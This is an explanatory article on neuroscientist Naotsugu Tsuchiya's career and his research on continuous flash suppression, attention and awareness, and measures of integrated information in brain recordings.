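# Naotsugu Tsuchiya: Career and Work in Consciousness Research

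## How did Tsuchiya come to study consciousness, and where has he worked?

Naotsugu (Nao) Tsuchiya is a Japanese neuroscientist who studies how brain activity relates to conscious experience. He is a professor at Monash University in Melbourne, where he leads the Monash Neuroscience of Consciousness laboratory. He also heads a laboratory at ATR (the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International), a research company in Kyoto Prefecture. He became known as a graduate student for continuous flash suppression, a technique he and Christof Koch published in 2005. It keeps an image shown to one eye out of awareness by flashing changing patterns at the other. Since then he has used brain recordings to test integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness. He also directs a research programme in Japan on qualia structure, the pattern of relations among a person's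 experiences.

A few terms recur throughout his work. Consciousness, also called "experience" or "awareness", means having any subjective experience at all, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Its level, which is high in waking and low or absent in dreamless sleep, differs from its content, which is whatever a person experiences at a given moment. Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience. In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2024), a seminar notice from Japan's National Institute for Physiological Sciences (NIPS), Tsuchiya explains the word as "what-it-feels-like". It can refer to anything from the redness of red to a whole moment of experience, so lecture slides by Tsuchiya (2025) distinguish a narrower use from a broader one.

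The neural correlates of consciousness are the smallest set of brain events sufficient for a given conscious experience. Researchers searching for them try to find which events go with an experience such as seeing red, and put off the harder question of why any physical event should come with a feeling. Attention is the brain's selection of some information over the rest. In his doctoral thesis, *Attention and Awareness*, Tsuchiya (2006) describes it as a gate to consciousness. Attention and awareness usually go together, and people who concentrate hard on one thing can miss a large object in plain view. Some psychologists concluded from such cases that nobody sees anything consciously without attending to it. Others, including Tsuchiya's early collaborator Jochen Braun, replied that people doing a demanding task at the centre of a scene still have some experience of its edges.

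### From Kyoto to Caltech

Tsuchiya took a science degree at Kyoto University between April 1996 and March 2000. According to his staff profile at Monash University, his undergraduate thesis was on how synapses form in cultured cerebellum from rat brain. The cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, still interests him. The same profile lists among his research questions why activity in the cortex gives rise to consciousness and activity in the cerebellum does not.

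In *Getting to know... Nao Tsuchiya*, a short Monash University staff interview, Tsuchiya says he chose his career because some electrochemical activity in the brain produces experience and some does not. He also likes that he can test ideas cheaply by using himself as a subject. He did so from the start, and several experiments in his thesis list him among the participants.

In his last year at Kyoto, Tsuchiya shared an office with Ryota Kanai, another future consciousness researcher, whom he calls "my best friend, colleague, and rival" in his thesis. Kanai went on to Utrecht. Tsuchiya applied to graduate schools in the United States and went there even though all of them turned him down. Shinsuke Shimojo, a Japanese scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), recommended him to Koch, who was already well known for arguing that neuroscience could study consciousness by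 looking for its neural correlates. In April 2000 Tsuchiya had five minutes to persuade Koch that he was desperate to work on the problem, which he recalled as "the most intense five minutes". Koch took him on as an unpaid volunteer, and that summer Tsuchiya entered Caltech's doctoral programme in Computation and Neural Systems, which had rejected him earlier the same year.

Tsuchiya and Kanai stayed friends after the move. They translated Koch's book *The Quest for Consciousness* into Japanese as a private project, and in 2012 they published a short introduction to qualia in the journal *Current Biology*. In June 2005, a month before his thesis defence, Tsuchiya won the award for best student presentation at ASSC 9, the ninth conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness.

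### The doctoral thesis

Tsuchiya defended the thesis on 18 July 2005, but it is dated 2006, so biographies date the doctorate to that year. In the introduction, Tsuchiya calls explaining how brains produce experience "the ultimate goal of my scientific career" but turns to a more tractable problem. A person in an experiment receives an input, has an experience and makes a response. To isolate the brain events that belong to the experience, an experimenter has to separate these three, ideally by holding two fixed and varying the third. Since that is seldom possible, each of the thesis's three lines of experiment holds one fixed. The longest used continuous flash suppression to keep an image invisible while its physical properties changed, and measured the afterimages it left.

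A second line of research kept the visual input fixed and varied attention. Tsuchiya began this work, his first project at Caltech, with Braun in April 2000. Participants looked at the centre of a screen and tried to detect small patches of drifting stripes off to one side. In half of the conditions, this was their only task. In the others, they also had to tell the letter T from the letter L at the centre, which was hard enough to leave little attention for anything else. The display was the same in both cases, so any difference in performance came from attention.

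The stripes were the new part. The visual system processes motion in at least two steps. Cells in the primary visual cortex detect the movement of individual edges, and cells in a later area, MT, combine these signals into the direction of a whole object. Tsuchiya and Braun wanted to activate the first step but not the second, so in one version of the display they mixed patches that moved in opposing directions. The signals from these patches largely cancel at the second step.

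Distraction made little difference when there was only one patch on the screen. Participants needed a contrast of 6.7 per cent to detect it with full attention and 7.6 per cent without. Distraction made a bigger difference when there were many patches. With a strong mask moving at right angles to the targets, the threshold for the mixed display rose from 9.1 per cent with full attention to 17.5 per cent without. When the patches all moved the same way and the mask was weaker, it rose from 3.5 to 14.6 per cent. Attention seems to matter for this kind of motion mainly because it reduces interference between neighbouring items. The result does not show that people can see motion with no attention at all, since the letter task may have left them some attention to spare.

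The thesis contradicts itself about how attention affects inhibition. The abstract describes the effect as specific to the orientation of the stripes and not their direction of travel, but the chapter reports that it is specific to direction and not orientation. The chapter is more reliable because, in its data, attention reduced interference from masks moving roughly the same way as the target but did not change interference from masks moving the opposite way. Tsuchiya did not expect the work to reach a journal. In his acknowledgements, he thanked Braun "even if our manuscript will never be published" and predicted that a brain-scanning sequel, which he had run in London with Geraint Rees in the summer of 2001, would take ten years to appear.

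The third line of experiments was about fear. In classical conditioning, a person or animal learns that a neutral signal predicts something unpleasant and starts to react to the signal. In delay conditioning, the unpleasant event arrives while the signal is still present. In trace conditioning, a gap separates the two, so the learner has to hold the signal in memory. Robert Clark and Larry Squire had reported in 1998, using puffs of air to the eye, that people acquired trace conditioning only if they noticed the connection, but acquired delay conditioning whether they noticed it or not. Other psychologists disputed this and held that all such learning requires awareness.

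With his colleague McKell Carter, Tsuchiya tried the comparison with mild electric shocks, which each participant set at a level "uncomfortable but not painful". The twenty-four people who remained after exclusions heard three kinds of two-second sound in mixed order. One ended together with a shock, another came three seconds before a shock, and the third was always safe. Electrodes on the fingers recorded skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Meanwhile, participants looked at one of three crosses to signal whether they thought a shock was likely, unlikely or uncertain. Tsuchiya used the gaze record to estimate when each person began to expect shocks more after a dangerous sound than after the safe one, then lined up the skin responses with that moment.

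Over the whole session, people learned the two dangerous sounds equally well. But their skin response to the trace sound diverged from their response to the safe sound just as they grasped the connection, while their response to the delay sound showed no such timing.

This fits Clark and Squire's view, but the support is weaker than Tsuchiya suggests in the thesis's introduction, where he calls delay conditioning independent of awareness. Depending on how strictly he defined awareness, between 7 and 19 of the 24 participants counted as aware of both connections. The effect was significant when "aware" meant expecting a shock more after one sound than after the other, but not when it meant expecting a shock after one and no shock after the other. Across participants, accurate expectation correlated with trace conditioning (0.48) and less clearly with delay conditioning (0.29), but the two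 correlations did not differ significantly. Even if learning doesn't correlate with awareness, that doesn't show that it can happen without awareness. Tsuchiya himself headed one part of the results "Negative evidence for unconscious delay conditioning".

He hoped this would lead to a test for consciousness in creatures that cannot speak. If trace conditioning requires awareness, an infant, mouse or fly that manages it is probably aware of something. Geneticists could then switch off one class of neurons at a time in mice and flies to find out which ones matter. But the argument depends on awareness being necessary for the learning, and seeing the two emerge at the same time in two dozen adults cannot establish that. "Awareness" here also means knowing that a sound predicts a shock, which is quite different from the experience of seeing red.

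### Posts since the doctorate

Tsuchiya stayed at Caltech as a postdoctoral researcher until 2010. According to Neurotree's *Naotsugu Tsuchiya*, an entry in an online family tree of academic mentors, his supervisor was Ralph Adolphs, who had served on his examination committees. The papers they published together in 2011 are about how part of the human brain processes emotion in faces, and how eye movements contaminate recordings from electrodes inside the skull.

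The grant that took him back to Japan was also based on recordings from many electrodes. It came from PRESTO (*Sakigake* in Japanese), a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) scheme that JST describes as funding for individual researchers. JST groups the grants into themed areas. Mitsuo Kawato, the head of ATR's brain research, oversaw Tsuchiya's area, on decoding and controlling information in the brain, and Shimojo was one of its advisers. According to JST's evaluation of the area, *「脳情報の解読と制御」研究領域 領域活動・評価報告書*, 111 researchers applied in the 2010 round and 12 received grants. Tsuchiya received 41 million yen for a project on how groups of neurons work together as consciousness fades or its content changes.

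Accounts of these years differ slightly. JST gives October 2010 as the start for the three-year projects in general and November 2010 for his. Tsuchiya named ATR in Kyoto as his workplace before Monash, but JST's visitors visited him in March 2011 at RIKEN, the national research institute, in Wako near Tokyo. The most likely explanation is that he was working in both places, since he was recording from monkeys with a laboratory at RIKEN. His author biography at The Conversation describes the return to Japan as "brief", which is fair for a stay of about fourteen months. The grant ran until March 2014, and he finished the project in Australia.

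He joined Monash as an associate professor in January 2012. From 2013 to 2017 he held a Future Fellowship from the Australian Research Council, a four-year award for mid-career researchers. The Wheeler Centre, a Melbourne literary institution, gives those dates in its speaker biography, *Nao Tsuchiya*. JST lists the fellowship under June 2012, which may be when he learned of the award. He became a full professor in January 2020, although his Monash profile biography still has the older title.

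Tsuchiya has kept professional ties to Japan. His Monash profile lists visiting posts at ATR from November 2010 and at Osaka University from December 2015. NII's *TSUCHIYA Naotsugu 土谷 尚嗣*, his entry in the national database of Japanese research grants, lists him as a guest associate professor in Osaka's engineering school in 2025. The same entry shows that he went from visiting researcher to laboratory head at ATR during 2023, probably in July, when a post with no title begins in researchmap's *土谷 尚嗣*, his page in a Japanese register of researchers. The five-year government grant for the qualia structure programme had started that April. ATR's staff list, *Organization* (2010), last revised in August 2024, names him as head of the Department of Qualia Structures.

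He still appears to hold his two main posts in late 2026. Monash University's *Nao Tsuchiya Lab home* lists him as professor and leader of the laboratory, and he lectured in Padua in October 2025 under both his Monash and ATR affiliations. ATR's brain research home page, which carries news from May 2026, still lists the qualia structure laboratory but does not name its head. The most recent dated record of his headship and of his guest post at Osaka is the grants database's entry for 2025.

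## What is continuous flash suppression, and what has it shown?

Continuous flash suppression (CFS) grew out of binocular rivalry, which happens when each eye looks at a different image. People see one image for a few seconds, then the other, and keep alternating rather than seeing a blend. Rivalry is useful for studying consciousness because the input to the eyes stays the same while the experience changes. But the switches come at random, and neither image stays hidden for long.

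Flash suppression, which Jeremy Wolfe described in 1984, gives better control over timing. One eye views an image for a while, then a new image flashes in front of the other eye and replaces the first in awareness. But the effect is brief, and the person has already seen the image the experimenter wants to hide.

CFS repeats the flash over and over. The participant looks through mirrors that show each eye a different part of a screen. One eye gets a still, grey image while the other gets a "Mondrian", a patchwork of randomly coloured squares named after the painter. A new patchwork replaces it every 100 milliseconds. Most people see only the changing squares.

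In *Continuous flash suppression reduces negative afterimages*, Tsuchiya and Koch (2005) timed the effect with 17 people who did not know the experiment's purpose. The grey image was an angry face, a blurred version of it, or a patch of tilted stripes, and participants pressed a key as soon as they saw any part of it. The image took an average of 4.3 seconds to appear with a stationary Mondrian, which produces ordinary rivalry, and 56 seconds with flashing Mondrians. In 40 of the 272 flashing trials, the image had not appeared when the trial ended at three minutes, so the true average for flashing Mondrians is longer.

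Fang Fang and Sheng He had a similar idea at about the same time. Tsuchiya and Koch published first, in July 2005, and their paper does not cite Fang and He. Later that year, in the same journal, Fang and He published brain scans of people viewing pictures kept invisible by changing patterns shown to the other eye. Researchers often cite both papers for the method, but Tsuchiya and Koch named it.

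### Why repeated flashes work

In the paper's *Supplementary Note*, Tsuchiya and Koch argue that flashing can't work simply by making the Mondrian a stronger competitor. In 1965 Willem Levelt had found that strengthening one image in rivalry mostly shortens the periods in which people see the other image, and does little to lengthen its own. Tsuchiya and Koch had four people track what they saw for a minute at a time, while the gap between flashes varied from 10 to 1,280 milliseconds. Suppression was most effective with gaps of 80 to 320 milliseconds, and people saw the Mondrians for more of the time mainly because each period of seeing them lasted longer, instead of the pattern Levelt had found.

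In Levelt's model, the length *t* of each period of seeing the Mondrian varies at random, with the probability density

f(t) = λ(λt)³e^(−λt) / 3!

where λ is the strength of the competing image, here a striped patch. The average period is 4/λ. Tsuchiya and Koch set λ to 2 for the patch and 1 for the Mondrian, so that people see the Mondrian for 2 seconds at a time and the patch for 4, roughly as in their rivalry data. A stronger Mondrian has a higher λ, but this only shortens the patch's periods.

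They therefore gave each flash a probability of working. If a person is seeing the Mondrians, a successful flash restarts the period of seeing them. If the person is seeing the patch, flashes have no effect for the first two seconds, and after that a successful one brings the Mondrians back immediately. The probability of success rises with the gap between flashes. At very fast rates each flash is unlikely to work, and at very slow rates there are too few flashes, so the best rate is in between.

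Tsuchiya and Koch chose the success probabilities to fit the total time for which people saw the Mondrians, so the match to that total is only weak evidence for the model. But the same probabilities also gave roughly the right length for each separate period. A version of the model without flash suppression, which they had adjusted just as freely, gave lengths that were far off.

Suppression can be measured by its depth as well as its duration. Depth is how much stronger a hidden image has to become before people detect it. Tsuchiya and Koch measured this with the vision scientist Randolph Blake and his colleague L. A. Gilroy. Participants pressed a button once a faint striped pattern had vanished from view. Either its upper or its lower half then gained contrast for half a second, and they had to say which, guessing if necessary. In his thesis, Tsuchiya reports that they needed an increase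 of 1.9 per cent without suppression, 6.2 per cent in rivalry and 44.7 per cent under CFS. The published version, *Depth of interocular suppression associated with continuous flash suppression* (2006), reports that the required increase rose threefold in rivalry and more than twentyfold under CFS.

A single flash, even at the best moment, raised the threshold to only about 13 per cent. Two, three or four flashes did little more, but five in a row raised it to 44.4 per cent, practically the full effect. Leaving out the first or last of the five reduced it to below 20 per cent. Tsuchiya, Koch and colleagues concluded that the depth of suppression in CFS comes from the accumulation of flashes, not from adding one flash to ordinary rivalry. This is a problem for the 2005 model, in which each flash works or fails on its own. In the thesis, Tsuchiya also considers that suppression may last so long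 because the pattern keeps changing. Neurons respond less over time to a fixed pattern, which helps the hidden image return, and a changing pattern may prevent this.

### Afterimages and the retina

Tsuchiya and Koch first applied CFS to negative afterimages, such as the pink patch people see on a grey wall after staring at a green patch. The standard explanation was that cells in the retina adapt to the image. If a person stares with one eye, then closes it and opens the other, no afterimage appears. Hiding the image through rivalry had also failed to weaken afterimages.

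But rivalry hides an image only intermittently, and Tsuchiya and Koch had noticed an unexpected lack of afterimages in their first experiment. The grey image stayed invisible for three minutes in 40 trials, and participants reported an afterimage in only one of them. So they showed 16 people two coloured striped patches in one eye and flashed Mondrians to the other eye, at the position of just one patch. After five seconds the screen went grey. In 87 per cent of the trials that produced any afterimage, the one from the hidden patch was weaker or missing. Both patches had fallen on the same retina for the same time, so the difference had to arise where signals from the two eyes meet.

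The Mondrians might have left faint afterimages of their own that interfered with the ones being measured. A control experiment tested this by showing six people three patches that went on and off every two seconds. Mondrians flashed over one patch while it was on, over another only while it was off, and never over the third. Participants gave the third patch's afterimage a rating of 10. They rated the afterimage 11.1 when the Mondrians appeared in the gaps and 5.85 when the Mondrians hid the patch, so hiding the patch gave a rating 47 per cent lower than flashing Mondrians in the gaps.

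The paper's main figure, a reduction in afterimage strength by half, comes from this measurement. Another measurement in the paper showed a smaller effect. Five people, including Tsuchiya, compared the afterimage of a hidden patch at 60 per cent contrast with those of visible patches. The best match was a visible patch at 42.7 per cent contrast, a drop of less than a third. With so few participants, "half" is best read as a rough estimate.

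It is harder to tell how completely the patch has to disappear. Tsuchiya and Koch varied the contrast and width of the stripes so that some patches were easier to hide than others. Across these conditions, the less often people saw any part of the patch, the weaker its afterimage tended to be. Visibility accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in afterimage strength under CFS and 76 per cent in rivalry. This relationship could explain why earlier rivalry studies had found no weakening. But when the images stayed the same, afterimages were no stronger on trials where the patch was visible for longer.

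The two findings are compatible, although the paper and the thesis both report them and call the combination paradoxical. One finding comes from comparing different kinds of image, and the other from comparing repeated trials with the same image. The settings that made a patch hard to see may also have reduced the brain's adaptation to it, whether or not the person glimpsed it on a given trial. The trial-by-trial result is also weak evidence, because the paper reports it for two conditions in which CFS worked poorly and the average afterimage was no weaker than normal. In the thesis, Tsuchiya adds a third analysis that also found no correlation, but visibility hardly varied in that case.

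Gilroy and Blake (2005), in *The interaction between binocular rivalry and negative afterimages*, found the main effect with a different method a few months later. They used ordinary rivalry but kept a striped pattern suppressed the whole time. The pattern still left a vivid afterimage, and people could tell which way the stripes ran, but the afterimage was weaker than when they had seen the pattern.

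So the retina contributes to afterimages, since an unseen image can produce one, but so does another site, which neither study identifies. Tsuchiya and Koch favour the cortex, but they note that one eye can inhibit the other's signals as early as the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between retina and cortex. They suggest that afterimages vanish when the adapted eye closes because the brain registers the darkness in that eye and cancels the afterimage, but they did not test this.

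### Attention without consciousness, and the reverse

Tsuchiya also used afterimages to argue that attending to something is different from being conscious of it. Other laboratories had found that paying attention to an image weakens its afterimage. In *Withdrawing attention enhances the intensity of afterimages*, a section of a draft of his thesis, Tsuchiya (2005) describes repeating the result with himself and four others, who counted the 4s in a stream of digits to take their attention off the image. If attending to an image were the same as being conscious of it, attention should have strengthened the afterimage, as seeing the image did.

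In *Attention and consciousness*, Koch and Tsuchiya (2007) extended this into a general argument that the two are distinct processes. They mean top-down attention, which people direct on purpose, rather than the kind that a sudden flash attracts. They first argue that attention and consciousness can't be identical because they have different functions. The eyes take in far more than the brain can process, so attention selects a small part of it. Consciousness, they propose, does something closer to the opposite by summarising the current situation for planning, language and decisions. But nobody has established what consciousness is for, so a critic can easily reject this argument.

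In the empirical part of their argument, Koch and Tsuchiya sort mental processes by whether they need top-down attention and whether they lead to a conscious experience.

| | Need not be conscious | Conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs no top-down attention** | Forming an afterimage | Getting the gist of a scene |
| **Needs top-down attention** | Priming, in which an unseen word affects the response to a later one | Noticing something unexpected |

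The evidence is stronger for attention without consciousness. In one CFS experiment, nude pictures that people could not see still attracted their attention, though among heterosexuals only nudes of the opposite sex did so. A patient known as GY, who had blindsight, responded to things in part of his visual field without consciously seeing them, and cues in that area sped up his reactions to targets there.

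The evidence for consciousness without attention comes mostly from experiments with a distracting central task, like the one Tsuchiya ran with Braun. During the task, people can still tell whether a scene at the edge of the screen contains an animal, but not whether a disc is red on the left and green on the right or the other way round. People also get the gist of a photograph shown for 30 milliseconds, which is too short for top-down attention to have much effect.

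Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues hold that nothing becomes conscious without attention. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that faces and natural scenes may draw some attention away from the central task. Van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch (2010), in *Consciousness and attention*, reply that the central task is sensitive enough that diverting any attention from it would lower people's scores, and the scores did not fall. They concede that behavioural experiments may never rule out a small amount of attention, and suggest temporarily switching off the brain's feedback connections in animals instead. Aru and Bachmann (2013), in *Phenomenal awareness can emerge without attention*, describe a continuing disagreement between Tsuchiya's group and researchers around Michael Cohen, who hold that consciousness requires top-down attention.

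The afterimage argument had a gap because the results for attention and for visibility came from different experiments with different images. Van Boxtel, Tsuchiya and Koch (2010), in *Opposing effects of attention and consciousness on afterimages*, varied both at once. Participants did an easy or a hard task at the centre of the screen, which left them more or less attention for a striped patch. CFS made the patch invisible in half of the conditions. Paying attention to the patch shortened its afterimage, while seeing the patch lengthened it, and neither effect depended on the other.

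CFS changes what the eyes receive as well as what the person sees, so the flashes themselves might have caused the effect attributed to visibility. Van Boxtel and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using natural changes in visibility, in rivalry and in Troxler fading, where an image at the edge of vision disappears if a person keeps their eyes still. The results were similar. They are hard to reconcile with the 2005 finding that chance glimpses made no difference to the afterimage, although the earlier experiment measured the afterimage's strength and this one measured its duration.

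The most serious objection is a failed replication. *Re-examining the influence of attention and consciousness on visual afterimage duration* (2017) used the same procedure with more people and more trials. Visibility again lengthened afterimages, but this time attention did too, reversing the original result for attention. This makes it hard to keep the original abstract's description of the findings as "clear evidence" that attention and consciousness influence perception differently.

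The broader claim that attention and consciousness are distinct processes doesn't require them to have opposite effects, since two distinct processes can have effects in the same direction. Van Boxtel (2017), in *Different signal enhancement pathways of attention and consciousness underlie perception in humans*, measured afterimages across the full range of contrasts. Consciousness affected them as a change in the original image's contrast would, while attention scaled the response to the image. A model in which the two work at successive stages could explain both patterns. The paper came out six months before the failed replication, so it isn't a reply to it. It is a better basis for separating the two processes than the 2010 result, though it still relies on afterimages and on one model.

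### Faces, fear and the depth of suppression

In the most popular use of CFS, called breaking CFS, researchers measure how long a hidden image takes to become visible. *Local motion governs visibility and suppression of biological motion* (2025) describes the method as widely adopted and gives the example of faces, which emerge sooner than other objects. Many researchers concluded that the brain recognises important things before people are aware of them and brings them into consciousness faster.

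Tsuchiya used CFS in this way with Adolphs, his postdoctoral supervisor, in *Intact rapid detection of fearful faces in the absence of the amygdala* (2009). Many neuroscientists thought the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, detects signs of danger quickly and unconsciously. Tsuchiya, Adolphs and colleagues tested a woman who had lost it on both sides and could not recognise fear in faces. She still detected fearful faces rapidly, and they broke through suppression early, as they do for other people. The amygdala therefore isn't necessary for that early response, and Tsuchiya and Adolphs proposed that it matters for recognising emotions and judging people. The study tested only one patient, but one clear exception is enough to count against the claim that the amygdala is essential.

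Researchers disagree about how much the brain processes an image under CFS. It clearly processes simple features. *Sustained invisibility through crowding and continuous flash suppression* (2014), a review, reports that unseen tilted lines make later lines appear tilted, and that an unseen background changes how bright a grey circle looks. Claims that the brain also processes faces, emotion and meaning are harder to defend because they often depend on breakthrough times. An image can break through early because the brain has processed its meaning, or just because it is easier to see.

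Alais, Blake and colleagues (2024), in *A new 'CFS tracking' paradigm reveals uniform suppression depth*, measured how deeply images are suppressed. They raised the contrast of a hidden image until it became visible, lowered it until it vanished again, and repeated the cycle many times. The difference between the two contrasts gives the depth of suppression, which breakthrough time alone cannot provide. Faces and striped patterns broke through at different contrasts, but the depth of suppression was about the same for every type of image. This points to a single mechanism, probably early in visual processing.

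An image that becomes visible at a lower contrast therefore also stays visible down to a lower contrast as it fades, when the person is already seeing it. Its advantage is not specific to unconscious processing, so breakthrough times are poor evidence that the brain has processed an image's meaning before the person sees it. The fearful faces in the 2009 study may also have emerged early because of visible features, such as wide eyes. If so, the patient's normal result would be weaker evidence of unconscious fear processing than it first seemed.

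## What has the Monash laboratory done, and how has it tested integrated information theory?

At Monash, Tsuchiya continued his work on attention and began using brain recordings to test theories of consciousness. According to Monash University's *Monash Neuroscience of Consciousness*, his laboratory studies consciousness and how it relates to functions such as attention and working memory. Its methods include psychophysics, which measures how people's judgements change with what an experimenter shows them. The group also records brain waves from the scalp (EEG) and analyses recordings from electrodes inside the brains of surgical patients and fruit flies.

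The laboratory has published negative results as well as positive ones. In its 2020 "Dream Catcher" experiment, analysts working blind looked for signs of dreaming in the strength of sleepers' brain rhythms and found none. In 2021 Thomas Andrillon, Tsuchiya and colleagues linked lapses of attention to slow, sleep-like waves in parts of the waking brain.

### Seeing with little attention

In the earlier experiments with a distracting central task, correct answers about the edge of the screen did not prove that people had seen anything there, since patients with blindsight can also answer correctly. The laboratory therefore asked people after each answer how confident they were. People who are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong have some insight into what they perceived. Tsuchiya calls this "metacognitive accuracy" and uses it as a proxy for conscious access.

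He described two such experiments in a conference talk, *Consciousness Without Attention and Large Capacity Conscious Memory, Investigated With Metacognition* (2017). In one, people searched a natural scene for a particular face, and the experimenters then tested their memory of the other faces. In the other, published with colleagues in 2018, people did a demanding task at the centre of the screen while judging either the gender of a face or the arrangement of colours in a patch at the edge. In both experiments people did much better with faces than they should have if attention were necessary, and their metacognitive accuracy was above chance. Tsuchiya limits the claim to "a certain class of stimuli", and Monash University summarises the 2018 paper as "you can see a lot – but not everything".

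Confidence ratings make it less likely that people were answering unconsciously, but they don't settle the old question of whether some attention still reached the edge of the screen. The 2018 paper's title is therefore suitably cautious in referring to the "near absence" of attention. *Using virtual reality to induce multi-trial inattentional blindness* (2024) gives evidence for the other side of the debate, because a sufficiently absorbing task in virtual reality made people miss things they were looking at directly.

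### Experience without reports

Reports also complicate brain recordings. If an experimenter compares trials on which people say they saw an image with trials on which they say they didn't, the difference in brain activity includes the activity involved in preparing and making the report. In 2015 Tsuchiya and colleagues proposed "no-report paradigms" to separate the brain activity related to seeing from the activity related to reporting. The experimenter works out what a person is seeing from a bodily sign, such as eye movements or pupil size. *The No-Report Paradigm* explains that, ideally, researchers first check the sign against people's reports and then use it alone.

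In *A new no-report paradigm*, Hesse and Tsao (2020) applied the method to macaques in binocular rivalry. They used the monkeys' eye movements to infer which image each monkey was seeing, while electrodes recorded from brain areas that respond to faces. The activity of many neurons followed the perceived image even though the monkeys reported nothing. But Hesse and Tsao could also decode the suppressed image on single trials, so these areas carry information about things the animal does not see.

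No-report studies have mostly confirmed the role of the back of the brain. According to *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026), activity there often tracks what people perceive even when they don't report it, while frontal activity is more closely related to the task and to introspection. The method is limited, however, because people who make no report may still notice and judge what they see. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026) points out that no-report studies do not try to remove these private judgements.

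### How integrated information theory works

Most searches for the neural correlates of consciousness start with the brain, but integrated information theory (IIT) starts with experience, first listing the properties that every possible experience has. *System Integrated Information* (2023) gives five: an experience exists for itself, is specific, is a unified whole, has definite borders, and has a structure of parts and relations. Unity means, for example, that someone who sees a red cup and hears a clock has one experience containing both.

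The second step is to turn each property into a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. A unified experience, for instance, needs a system that loses some of its power to affect itself no matter how you divide it. The third step is to identify the experience with the system's cause-effect structure, the full pattern of ways in which the system's parts constrain its past and future. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) explains that the quality of an experience corresponds to this structure, and its quantity to Φ, which measures how far the whole exceeds its parts.

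A purely feedforward system, in which signals travel only forwards, therefore has a Φ of zero, however sophisticated its behaviour. It has no feedback connections, so cutting them would change nothing.

Calculating Φ requires a table with the probability of each possible next state given each possible current state. Four on-off units have 16 states, but 300 units have about 10⁹⁰, and a human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons. Ideally, the experimenter would fill in the table by forcing the system into each state, which nobody can do with a living brain. The calculation must also find the division that does the least damage. There are 14 ways to divide four units into separate groups and 115,974 ways to divide ten. Researchers would have to repeat this search for every set of units that might form the conscious system, and at every scale of space and time.

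A much simpler measure conveys the basic idea. It takes the information that a whole system's past gives about its present, and subtracts the information that each part's past gives about that part's own present:

whole minus parts = I(A and B together) − [I(A) + I(B)]

Suppose A and B are units that can each be 0 or 1, and at every step each copies the other's previous value. All four combinations are equally likely. The pair's past state determines its present state exactly, so it gives 2 bits of information about the present. A's past gives no information about A's present, which depends only on B's past, and the same is true of B with the roles reversed. Subtracting the information in the parts from the information in the pair gives 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits. If each unit copied itself instead, the pair's past would still give 2 bits, but each unit's past would give 1 bit about its own present,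 so the result would be 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits.

This measure differs from IIT's full Φ, which considers the causes and effects of every subset of units in a particular state, and it isn't a reliable substitute. If A and B always match and never change, the pair's past gives 1 bit about its present, and each unit's past gives 1 bit about its own. Subtracting the units' total from the pair's leaves −1 bit, and a negative amount of integration makes little sense. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (2024), a study of anaesthesia and severe brain injury, the original whole-minus-parts measure did not fall consistently when people lost consciousness, although a revised version did.

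### Measures for real recordings

Tsuchiya's main partner in developing better measures has been Masafumi Oizumi, who also helped to build the theory. Oizumi was first author of the 2014 paper that set out its third version, *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. Tsuchiya did not co-write that paper, and neither he nor Oizumi co-wrote the paper on the fourth version, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023).

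One measure Oizumi and Tsuchiya developed is Φ* ("phi star"). It replaces the simple subtraction with an estimate of how much information about the past an observer could still extract while wrongly assuming that the parts were independent. Φ* is the amount by which this estimate falls short of the information in the whole system. It can never be negative or exceed the information in the whole system, which removes the problem with the matching units.

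The other approach came from their work with Shun-ichi Amari, a mathematician at RIKEN. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, treated integration as a distance. The journal *PNAS* published the paper in 2016. Let p be the probabilities that describe how the real system behaves, and let q be the probabilities for a model in which some connections are missing. Integrated information is then the smallest possible divergence between the two:

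Φ = min D(p ‖ q)

where q ranges over every model in which each part's present depends on its own past but not on the past of the other parts. Cutting other connections in the same way gives other well-known quantities, including mutual information and transfer entropy (a measure of influence from one signal to another). The framework therefore shows how measures that researchers had proposed separately are related. Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, went on to compare four versions of integrated information and found that they form hierarchies. But a sound mathematical measure can still be a poor measure of consciousness, so Tsuchiya's group turned to brain recordings.

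### Patterns in the human brain

If IIT is right, similar experiences should have similar patterns of integrated information. Haun, Oizumi and colleagues, with Tsuchiya as senior author, looked for such a match in six neurosurgical patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain (*Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, 2017). The main task used continuous flash suppression. Each trial had two 200-millisecond intervals, only one of which contained a face. Patients said which interval it was and rated how clearly they had seen the face. The same face at the same contrast was sometimes visible and sometimes not, so differences between those trials could not come from the image.

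Haun and colleagues analyzed four recording channels at a time. Four channels contain 11 subsets of two or more, so calculating Φ* for each subset gives a pattern of 11 values. They then tested whether patterns from trials with the same experience resembled one another. For comparison, they did the same with entropy, which measures how variable the signals are, and with mutual information, which includes the information that each channel's past carries about its own present.

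Across 22 combinations of patient, task and electrode location, Φ* patterns matched what people saw better than either alternative (p < 0.001 for both). The advantage also appeared in each of the three patients for whom the researchers could compare trials with faces of identical contrast. In one patient, four channels over the right fusiform gyrus, an area involved in seeing faces, produced a similar pattern whenever the patient saw a face, whether under flash suppression, just before a mask, or in plain view. Most of the plain-view trials required no response, so reporting is unlikely to explain the similarity.

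At most locations, the match was no better than chance. The main analysis also used the channels where Φ* rose most after an image appeared, which could have favoured Φ*. When Haun and colleagues selected channels using the other measures, Φ* still did best, but the matches were generally weaker. They also treated the 22 conditions as independent, although these came from only six people.

Even a perfect match would not establish that the pattern *is* the experience. Haun and colleagues point out that Φ* can be understood as a way of removing noise, so it might track perception better simply for that reason. Each electrode also sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, while the structure that matters in IIT might be at a much finer scale. Haun and colleagues describe the work as "not a direct test of IIT". Its value is in showing that interactions between channels carried information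 about what people saw that the other measures captured less well.

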